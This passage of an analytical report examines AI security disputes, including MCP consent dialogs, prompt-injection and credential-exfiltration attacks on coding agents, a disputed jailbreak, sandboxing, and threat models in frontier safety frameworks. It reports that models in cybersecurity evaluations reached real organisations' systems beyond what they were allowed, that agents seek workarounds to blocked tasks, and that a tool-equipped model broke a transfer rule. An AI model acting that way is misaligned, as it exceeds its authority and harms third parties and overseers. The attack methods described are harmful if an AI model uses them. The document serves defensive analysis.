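3. If an application lets outsiders choose the command, the application should check it.
4. So the attacker either crossed no boundary or crossed one that the application's developer should have guarded.
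5. So neither the protocol nor the agent has a vulnerability.

Each premise fits some of the cases, but none fits all four.

### What the user agreed to

When a developer first opens a folder, Claude Code shows a dialog that reads "Is this a project you created or one you trust?", with yes preselected. If the project's files define an MCP server and approve it in advance, the server starts as soon as the developer presses Enter, before the model has done anything. The server runs with the developer's full rights, so it can read cloud credentials and the source code of other projects.

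Anthropic told Utevsky that this dialog is the security boundary for the project's whole configuration. An earlier flaw, CVE-2025-59536, crossed that boundary because it let a server start before the dialog appeared. When the server starts after the dialog appears, Anthropic considers the boundary to have worked as designed.

Utevsky accepts that Anthropic can draw the boundary there, but argues that the developer's consent is uninformed. The dialog mentions reading, editing and executing files "here", but the server can reach the whole machine. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* also reports that an earlier version of the dialog warned that the project could run code through MCP. That version let the developer trust the folder with MCP switched off. Anthropic removed the warning and the option in version 2.1.

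Three other coding agents also start a project's servers after a single keypress, though some of them tell the developer more.

| Agent | Warns about MCP | Lists the servers | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Claude Code guards a similar setting more carefully. If a project's files would switch off its permission prompts, it shows a second warning in red, with refusal preselected. Utevsky considers starting an arbitrary program more dangerous, because the program runs regardless of what the model decides. Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces, and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence on one of them. This may explain the different treatment, but it doesn't show that developers know what will run.

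Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* sets a stricter standard for applications that offer one-click set-up of local servers. They must show the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous and get explicit approval. Whether trusting a folder counts as one-click set-up is debatable, although one keypress starts a new local server. If it does, none of the four dialogs seems to meet the standard, since even Gemini's lists the servers only by name. DeepJack, a later attack on Cursor, illustrates why users need to see the full command. Cursor's dialog displayed the command, but it scrolled out of view before the user approved it.

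Consent can work as a boundary only if someone sees a prompt that describes what will happen. Automated builds show no prompt because there is no screen to display it on. Many projects run Claude Code automatically on proposed changes, which may come from strangers, and Anthropic's official tool for running it on GitHub enables the project's MCP servers automatically. In a test on Adversa's own project, the build machine's environment variables, including a planted secret, reached the researchers' collector within seconds. Whoever set up the automation did so before the stranger had written anything, so if Anthropic argued that this setup counted as consent, it would amount to consent to whatever anyone might submit later.

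LayerX's calendar attack similarly went beyond what the user had agreed to. The user had agreed to connect the calendar and install the extension, but not to let anyone who could send an invitation decide what the extension would run.

Whether the user has to click also affects which tools get a CVE. OX Security found several coding tools in which injected text could change the settings that determine which local servers start. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists a CVE for only one of them, Windsurf, which made the change without asking the user. The others, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, require at least one click, so their vendors' standards don't count the problem as a vulnerability, even if the user can't tell what the change does.

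A company's administrators can act before this argument is settled by installing settings that stop Claude Code from starting servers defined in a project. The project's own files can't override these settings.

### Code that already has the user's rights

Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) *Security Policy* describes one of the most common behaviours that the protocol's maintainers list as intentional. The SDK doesn't protect an application from a malicious server that the application runs over stdio, because such a server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". It also doesn't protect the server from a malicious application, and the policy says that the transport "is not a sandbox". A report is out of scope if it shows only that the application or the server can crash or stall the other. It is in scope if an attacker can reach the same code over one of MCP's network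 transports, or can escape from a sandbox.

This reasoning fits Mitiga's case well. The attacker begins with a malicious package that already runs on the developer's machine. Claude Code keeps the tool servers' addresses and the access tokens in one file that the developer's programs can edit. Code with the developer's rights could presumably have copied the tokens straight from that file, so changing an address crosses no further boundary inside Claude Code. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic classified the finding as out of scope two days after Mitiga sent it.

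Changing the address does help the attacker in another way, because the package can restore the false address whenever someone corrects it. If the company replaces the stolen tokens, the attacker gets the new ones too, so investigators need to remove the package first. This is a serious compromise of the company, and it can extend to its Jira and GitHub accounts. But it doesn't refute a claim about Claude Code unless Anthropic had promised to protect tokens from code that already runs as the developer.

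In the other three cases, the attacker doesn't begin with running code. Utevsky's attacker has only text in a repository, LayerX's can only add a calendar event, and OX's may be a stranger using a web page. The reply that local code already has the user's rights doesn't explain how the attacker got to choose the code, which is the point in dispute. The exclusion for crashes and stalls doesn't cover OX's finding either. Still, OX's attackers mostly reached the SDK through the products' own web interfaces, so it is arguable whose flaw it was.

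Anthropic treats some attackers on the user's machine as outsiders. In April LayerX reported that any Chrome extension, even one with no permissions, could send commands to Claude's extension. Anthropic released a fix on 6 May, but LayerX got around it within a day. So VentureBeat's summary, that Anthropic answered every report with some version of "the user consented", is too sweeping.

### Who should check the command

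LangChain, which makes a popular library for building AI applications, told OX that application authors are responsible for checking untrusted input. This reply appears in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author develops a security gateway for agents. FastMCP's developers, who make another library, replied that stdio starts a program by design.

This position has a reasonable technical basis. The transport exists to start whatever program the application names, and it cannot check which programs the application's developer would approve of. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic's best counterargument is that filtering commands in the SDK would either break the transport or move the harmful part one layer down.

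OX's test of Flowise, another tool for building AI workflows, supports both sides. Flowise had followed the vendors' advice by allowing only certain programs and removing special characters. OX got around this filter in one step by passing its command through a permitted program. OX concludes that filtering by individual applications isn't enough. But one of OX's own proposals, a list of permitted programs in the SDK, could fail in the same way.

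OX also proposes that developers define complete commands in advance and let users only choose among them, which would have stopped the attack on Flowise. A less drastic option is to block arbitrary commands unless the developer passes a setting whose name makes the danger plain. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, said in TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* that this would keep the protocol useful. The setting wouldn't protect a product whose developer had switched it on carelessly, but it would warn that developer, and reviewers could search the code for it.

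The value of a safer default depends on how often developers get this wrong. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* counts more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimates up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The 150 million downloads are weak evidence, because an application that hard-codes its commands is safe from this attack. The product list in OX's advisory is more persuasive. Its 17 entries, 12 of them with CVEs, include the LiteLLM gateway. The default assumes that applications will check the command, and so many development teams failed to do this that the assumption is clearly unreliable. That doesn't make the SDK's behaviour a vulnerability under MCP's own threat model, but it suggests that the threat model suits its users badly.

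CVE numbers don't track severity very well here. LangFlow's entry has none, although a stranger could take over an exposed copy without logging in.

Accounts differ on how strongly Anthropic defended the default. OX's main post quotes only the word "expected" from Anthropic, and elsewhere paraphrases the company as calling the design a secure default. VentureBeat notes that this characterisation comes from OX, and that "expected" is the only word Anthropic is on record as using. Flyingpenguin, however, apparently drawing on OX's longer report, quotes Anthropic as writing "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". If the quotation is accurate, OX's paraphrase is fair, but the quotation still reached the public through OX, and Anthropic has published no statement of its own.

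The wording matters because a behaviour can be both expected and dangerous. Calling it a secure default implies that developers who do nothing special will be safe, and OX's 17 entries are evidence against that. Flyingpenguin also reports that after OX first wrote to Anthropic in January, Anthropic updated MCP's security documentation to advise caution with stdio adapters. The advice may help later developers, but it came too late for products already built.

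### Intrusions through another company

In November 2025 OpenAI told its API customers that an attacker had copied data about some of them from Mixpanel, a company that measured how people used OpenAI's API website. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts, passwords or API keys. OpenAI stressed that nobody had breached its own systems.

Whether OpenAI suffered a compromise depends on the security goal. Intruders stayed out of OpenAI's own systems, so if the goal was to protect those systems, only Mixpanel was compromised. OpenAI was compromised too if the goal was to keep customers' account details from outsiders, because sending those details to Mixpanel had made Mixpanel part of the trusted computing base for that goal. Customers are likely to care more about who has their details than about whose server they came from. On the coding-agent path,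 the relay holds the account with the provider, so a similar incident would expose the relay's details rather than the developer's.

In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken its bug-bounty rules. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

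On these facts, Anthropic suffered a compromise under either kind of goal, because outsiders entered its systems and reached its customers' details. They got in through the third party's software, so its supplier may be partly responsible, but the compromise was still Anthropic's. The researchers' motives don't change whether the goals failed. Testers authorised by a company in advance don't count as outsiders, but only as long as they keep to the terms.

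Those terms can be narrow. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, but they must exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and they must not keep any data they collect. The February 2025 version also excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, so an intrusion through outside software might be covered if Anthropic ran the software itself, but not if the supplier did.

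Subject to Anthropic's discretion, the policy also excludes phishing, compromises that involve an insider, hijacked dependencies and adversarial testing of the models. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, go to a separate address. The scope of a bug-bounty or disclosure programme determines which reports a company will handle through that channel, and on what terms. An attack outside that scope can still cause harm. An attacker who phishes an administrator and copies the customer database has compromised the company, even though a report of the phishing would be out of scope.

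### A disputed jailbreak and its consequences

In June 2026 a jailbreak contributed to the withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called the US administration about a finding by Amazon. The administration was also worried about Chinese access to Anthropic's Mythos models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) gives both dates.

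People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*) that the jailbreak let Fable write proofs of concept, which are programs that demonstrate a software flaw. Attackers can adapt these programs, but security teams also use them to understand and fix flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw a copy of the finding, wrote that the prompts involved were for defensive work, not mass exploitation. Moussouris also thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

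After speaking to technical staff involved, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the capability didn't seem unique to Anthropic's models. Neither critic was entirely neutral. Moussouris appears to be the outside expert Anthropic had asked to assess the finding, and Stamos organised an open letter against the restrictions, which nearly 150 security leaders signed. But most other people had only second-hand accounts of what Amazon had found.

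If the safeguard was meant to stop Fable from ever writing a working proof of concept, it failed when one prompt succeeded. Anthropic's stated goal was weaker. It said that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that it tried to make them either narrow or very expensive to produce. A jailbreak that unlocks only proofs of concept could well be narrow, and if so, Anthropic met its stated goal.

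To judge how serious the finding was, an outsider would need to know how many kinds of harmful request the jailbreak unlocked, how much work it took to find, and how much Fable's answers added to what attackers could get from other models. Axios' sources gave no figures for any of these. The government may also have had a stricter goal in mind than Anthropic did, in which case the two could agree on every fact and still reach opposite conclusions.

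### What a report of compromise must state

To check a report of compromise, a reader needs to know which goal failed, which boundary the attacker crossed, what the attacker could already do, and in which deployment it happened.

| Case | Goal | Boundary | Attacker's starting powers | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustFall on a laptop | No outsider runs code on the machine | Between a project's files and the machine | Can write the project's files | The developer presses Enter in a dialog |
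| TrustFall in a build | No outsider reads the build's secrets | Between a proposed change and the build machine | Can propose a change | Automated, with no dialog |
| OX and LangFlow | No outsider runs commands on the server | Between the web interface and the server | Can reach the web interface | A copy open to the internet |
| Mitiga | No outsider gets the developer's tokens | Disputed | Already runs code as the developer | Claude Code on the developer's machine |
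| Mixpanel | No outsider reads customers' details | Around Mixpanel's systems | Not stated in OpenAI's notice | OpenAI's API website |
| Amazon's finding | Disputed | Between users and restricted abilities | Presumably an ordinary account | Fable 5 as released |

The attackers' initial capabilities distinguish Mitiga's case from OX's more clearly than any severity rating does, because Mitiga's attacker already has most of what OX's attacker is trying to get. How the software is deployed can matter just as much. LangFlow's makers designed it for local use, and this attack is far less of a threat to a copy that outsiders can't reach.

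A report should also distinguish compromises that happened from those that could happen. OX ran commands on six live platforms, so the platforms' security goals did fail, although only researchers were responsible. OX also estimated that 200,000 instances were vulnerable, but these are opportunities for compromise, and most of them may never have been attacked.

A real compromise may leave little evidence. Utevsky warns that a clean Claude log doesn't prove that nothing ran, because TrustFall's program runs before Claude Code shows its normal prompt. On this advice, a company that has opened untrusted projects in Claude Code without blocking the projects' servers should replace any credentials that could be reached from the machines it used.

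The company on the coding-agent path can't yet write such a report about the mystery library. It knows the deployment and can state a goal, that no outsider chooses what its developers install. But it doesn't know which boundary an attacker crossed, if any, or what powers the attacker started with. Both would differ between a dishonest relay, a poisoned bug report and a tampered package proxy. If the model chose the library without any outsider's influence, the goal was met and there is no compromise to report.

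## One model in several deployment contexts

A report of a compromise has to name the deployment because the same model can resist an attack in one setting and fail to resist it in another. VentureBeat describes results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

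A deployment context is a setting in which a model runs, with its own users, permissions, intermediaries and safeguards. The table compares six common contexts.

| Context | Who controls the safeguards | What the model can reach | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The provider | A temporary workspace on the provider's servers, and services the user connects | The provider, the user |
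| Direct API | The provider for the model and its filters, the customer for instructions and tools | Whatever the customer connects | The provider, the customer |
| Another company's cloud platform | The model's developer, the cloud company and the customer | Whatever the customer connects | The cloud company, sometimes at the developer's request, and the customer |
| Local coding agent | The provider for the model, the user and administrators for permissions | Project files, and often much of the user's machine | The user at each step, administrators, the provider |
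| Unattended build pipeline | Whoever configured the pipeline, plus the provider | Source code, build secrets, any network the build machine can use | Administrators, usually afterwards |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs them | Whatever that person connects | Only that person |

The cloud row can change while the model stays the same. Amazon's cloud business offers Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock, which keeps data within Amazon's infrastructure, and through a platform that Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for (AWS, 2026). At the launch in June 2026, even Bedrock customers had to let Anthropic retain and review their prompts, and AWS warned that this data would leave its security boundary. Under the current policy in AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon does any human review itself and shares nothing with the model's developer, so a company's June assessment of who could read its prompts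 would now be wrong.

The power to intervene also varies. InfoQ (2026) reports that when the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had to ask Amazon to cut off Bedrock users' access to them. Nobody can cut off access to downloaded weights, because a copy runs without contact with its developer. Whoever runs it can also remove the filters or retrain the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days, but exempts four OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download. This lack of control over downloaded copies may be the reason for the exemption.

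### How Anthropic contains Claude

In May 2026, Anthropic explained how it limits what Claude can do in three products. Willison (2026) welcomed the account because few sandboxes come with documentation good enough for outsiders to judge how far to trust them.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risks into three categories. User misuse covers careless requests as well as malicious ones. Model misbehaviour means harmful actions that nobody asked for. External attackers work through tools, files or the network. Training and filters make all three less likely, but they affect only what the agent tends to do, while limits on its environment determine what it can do. For example, if a password never enters the sandbox, the agent can't leak it from there, whoever or whatever caused the attempt.

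Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each product.

| Product | Typical user | Isolation | What the agent can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | The general public | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Very little, since the container lasts for one session |
| Claude Code | Developers | A sandbox on the user's machine, with requests for approval | The project folder, and more if the user approves it |
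| Claude Cowork | Office workers | A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system | The folders the user has shared |

On claude.ai, Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and keep customers' sessions apart. The other two products run on the user's computer, and they differ because their users aren't equally able to supervise. A developer can usually read a command and judge whether it is safe. Most Cowork users can't, so Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary.

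Even developers were unreliable supervisors. Claude Code originally required approval for every command, file change or network connection. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests mounted up. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless and Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous ones users approved. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent write inside the project folder and blocks the network by default, which cut the requests by 84%. A later option, auto mode, uses a classifier to approve commands. Because the classifier stops only about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, Anthropic recommends auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox.

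Two failures happened over network paths that the design permitted. Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to send the user's files through that API to an attacker's Anthropic account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* concludes that approving a domain grants access to every function reachable through it. Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying that machine's own session token. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

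The other failure came in an internal exercise in February 2026, when a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Tallam and Miller had criticised CaMeL for trusting the user's request, and this attack exploited the same kind of trust. Anthropic's filters are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic could have stopped the attack.

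Anthropic also changed Cowork's design for practical reasons. The agent originally ran entirely inside the virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working when the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and left the commands it runs inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, and now treats them like any other software the user installs. The virtual machine also prevents companies' own security software from monitoring what happens inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they can't watch the agent live.

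### When a finding carries over

Suppose tests support a security claim in context 1. Let K be the components inside the trust boundary, C the attacker's powers, A the actions the agent has authority to take, and O the checks that can stop it. The claim carries over to context 2, with the same security goal, if

K₂ = K₁, C₂ ⊆ C₁, A₂ ⊆ A₁ and O₂ ⊇ O₁.

The claim carries over to context 2 if the components are the same, the attackers are no stronger, the agent's authority is no wider and the oversight is no weaker than in context 1. If one condition fails, the claim may still be true in context 2, but it needs new evidence. A finding that an attack *works* carries over to contexts where attackers are at least as strong, authority is at least as wide and oversight is no stronger. The credential theft, for example, should also work on another copy of Claude Code that can read the same file and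 reach the internet.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with extra cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. When Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5 resisted attacks on agents, it applied the result to Fable 5 "by extension". This is reasonable because resistance to prompt injection comes mostly from the model, and filters that only block requests shouldn't make injection easier. Results from a test of harmful cybersecurity requests couldn't reasonably be extended this way, because Fable 5 passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

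In the same tests, Mythos 5 had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that claude.ai adds to each conversation. A finding that claude.ai now handles these conversations well doesn't show that the model does so through the API, where customers write their own system prompts.

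For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the API and the chat website, using nine benchmarks and running each question five times. Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts and changing the API's settings didn't reliably close the gap.

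Most of these benchmarks test ability rather than security, and providers don't disclose exactly which model version answers on their websites, so part of the gap may come from different models. The result still matters to a company testing its relay, because if it took its reference answers from the chat website instead of the API, it could accuse an honest relay of substitution. Even within one context, a finding about a named model can go out of date, because providers often update models without announcing it, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns.

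Because the coding-agent path adds the gateway and the relay, a test of Claude Code connected directly to Anthropic can't show that tool calls reach this developer unaltered.

On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 5–6% of the time within 100 adaptive attempts. The 5–6% figure is also an upper limit for an attacker who gets only one of those attempts, but the 0.1% figure doesn't apply to an attacker who can keep trying, such as a stranger who can file any number of bug reports.

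**Authority.** Cowork can mount a folder so that the agent can edit files but not delete them, or can only read them. If a test shows that an injected instruction can't delete anything when the agent can edit files, the finding also holds when the agent can only read them.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told two models not to transfer more than $1,000 at a time in a simulated bank, and not to split larger sums to get around the limit. When Llama 3.1 could only write text, it never advised breaking the rule. With the same prompts and a tool for making transfers, it broke the rule or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. Both models are old and fairly weak, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The abstract overstates the contrast by reporting perfect compliance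 without tools, although Mistral 7B gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of some text-only tests. Still, the experiment shows that a model's good answers as a chatbot are poor evidence of how it will behave as an agent that can act.

Reducing an agent's authority limits the damage it can do, but doesn't necessarily make it behave better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that agents often look for other ways to finish a task they can't complete as intended. So a rate of misbehaviour measured in one context may not apply in another with narrower permissions, even when a limit on the damage still holds.

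**Oversight.** Anthropic supplies a container in which Claude Code can run unattended. If tests show that the container keeps an unattended agent from reaching a password, the finding also holds when a developer reviews each command, as long as the developer's only power is to refuse commands. If the developer can also let a command run outside the container, the protection can fail in a new way.

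A finding that developers catch dangerous commands in Claude Code doesn't necessarily apply to Cowork's users, who may not understand what they are approving. It applies even less to an automated build, where nobody sees a consent dialog.

Some pairs of contexts can't be ranked. Cowork gives the agent less access than Claude Code does, but its users supervise less well, so results for one product don't automatically hold for the other. Cowork's redesign also changed which components run inside the virtual machine. Local MCP servers now run outside it, so any earlier evidence that it confined a malicious one would no longer apply.

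### Test environments

A test environment is also a deployment context, and often a riskier one than the finished product. Evaluators who want to measure a model's full abilities switch off the safeguards included in the product, so safety depends heavily on how well the test environment is isolated.

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, so the boundary existed only in the prompts.

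The models had permission to attack a fictional target, but they went outside the exercise. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar advises companies that test their own security with agents to assume an agent can reach the whole internet until they have shown that their containment prevents it.

In September Anthropic reported that the review's first search had missed a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. In July Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, but it now thinks the models also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its tests before release had not revealed problems this serious.

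These results don't transfer directly to the released products, which have more safeguards. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked all three original incidents, and that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Newer models did better in a simulated version of one incident, but they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour there may not predict what they would do on a real network. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem.

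Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The company on the coding-agent path could likewise check its build pipeline by trying to reach an outside address from the build machine before an agent runs there.

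## Rules that make developers say whom they defend against

Intel, AMD and the vendors in the disputes over MCP chose for themselves which attackers to exclude from their threat models. Developers of the most capable AI models now have less freedom to leave that choice unstated. The EU's AI Act requires them to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet that duty. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code.

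Measure 6.1 of the Code requires a signatory to define a security goal that specifies which threat actors it intends to stop, including "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The goal must account for the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models. The signatory therefore has to write down the attackers in C, and the Code sets the minimum it must include.

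Whether a provider met its security goal can depend on who stole the model, which investigators often can't establish. For example, if the goal covers criminal gangs but not foreign intelligence services, the provider has failed to meet it when a gang steals the model, but not when an intelligence service steals it in the same way.

The Code's security commitment also covers only theft of a model's weights and unauthorised access to them, and it exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A relay that alters tool calls doesn't touch the weights, so a provider could meet a very strict security goal without making the developer on the coding-agent path any safer from the relay.

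The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published four months before the final Code, was stricter. It required at least Security Level 3 on a scale from RAND, a US research institute. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included the same minimum in its *Safety and Security Framework*, a template it wrote for companies at that stage. The final Code sets no such minimum. A provider must defend against both outsiders and insiders, but it decides how capable an outsider it has to stop.

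### RAND's five classes of attacker

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the effort behind them.

| Class | Typical attacker | Comparable effort | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One capable person for several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person for several weeks | $10,000 |
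| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people for a year, with state resources | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable state agencies, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion |

Each class has a matching security level. For example, a system at Security Level 3 (SL3) can likely stop attacks up to OC3. The wording is weaker at the top level, SL5, where a system "could plausibly" stop a top-priority state operation.

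The RAND report also lists concrete measures for each level, but the lists aren't meant as a compliance standard. A company that says it aims for SL3 is usually naming the kind of attacker it wants to defend against, not promising to complete a checklist.

Later publications extend the scale. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the top level into requirements for data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies five similar levels to the know-how behind AI models, which is harder to guard because it can leak in a short conversation. RAND calls this version "conditional rather than prescriptive" because it describes the protection a company would probably need against a given attacker, but lets the company decide which attacker to defend against.

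### Whom three developers leave out

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could help people cause severe harm with biological weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind accepts that state actors might want to steal models that could help with cyberattacks, but thinks stronger security for these models is probably not worth the harm to innovation, partly because automated defences could limit the damage. The framework recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research and SL4 for models that can fully automate it.

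For weapons, the argument is that the people who would gain most from a stolen model have low to medium resources, so they are unlikely to pose an OC3 threat. That was more convincing when attackers needed the skills themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. RAND classifies operations by their capability, so one person whose AI agents do the work of ten professionals belongs in OC3. A poorly funded group that got around such a model's safeguards could move into a higher class without spending much more.

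Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving a set of protections called ASL-3. The attackers that ASL-3 security is meant to stop are listed only in the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). They are criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees and state programmes that use untargeted methods. The 2025 version excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, insiders working for a state, and "sophisticated insiders". The last term is misleading because it means anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, whatever their skill.

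Anthropic added sophisticated insiders to the exclusions on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first activated ASL-3. It gave two main reasons in its changelog. First, the danger it has in mind requires many people to have a model without safeguards, and a jailbreak is more likely than theft to bring that about. Second, few employees could steal the weights. The second reason looks weak, since a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards.

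For more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4. Once models can automate AI research, it thinks a developer's controls should hold even against its own chief executive. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the main justification for this as a collective action problem, in which less careful companies may take the lead if one company slows down to add protections and the others don't. Google DeepMind attaches a similar condition to its own SL4 recommendation. Protection against states therefore depends partly on the assumption that competitors will adopt similar protections.

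In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI promises protection against "external and internal adversaries" and requires detailed threat models, but doesn't specify how capable an outside attacker those models must cover. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same year, criticizes the security appendix for consisting mostly of principles. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the European and Californian rules, has sections on weights, access and insiders that closely match the Code's headings, but it doesn't name a class of outside attacker either.

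This isn't necessarily a breach of the Code. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary, and the full version sent to the EU's AI Office may name the attackers. But a customer who reads only the public version can't tell whether a theft by a state or a well-funded gang would count as a failure.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, in a post that still linked to the 2025 version. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* had reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version.

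### Copied weights and no known harm

Laws on AI incidents differ on whether a failed security goal requires a report even if nobody has been hurt. If an attacker copies a frontier model's weights from the cloud company that hosts it, and nobody knows of any harm yet, this is still a compromise by the definition used here, because the weights were supposed to stay secret.

California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A California Legislature analysis of the bill records that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Injury is still not required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic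 risk. Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered theft of weights if the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer could hardly have denied that losing a dangerous model to an unknown thief was such evidence. The governor signed the act in December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The act applies from 1 January 2027.

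The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider could argue that the copying of weights alone causes none of these, although the loss of something so valuable might count as harm to property. Commitment 9 of the Code removes this doubt for signatories, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes the exfiltration of weights.

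| Rule | Must the developer report the theft? | Time limit for reportable incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, until it results in death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Very likely | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Probably not, because it largely follows California's definitions | 72 hours |
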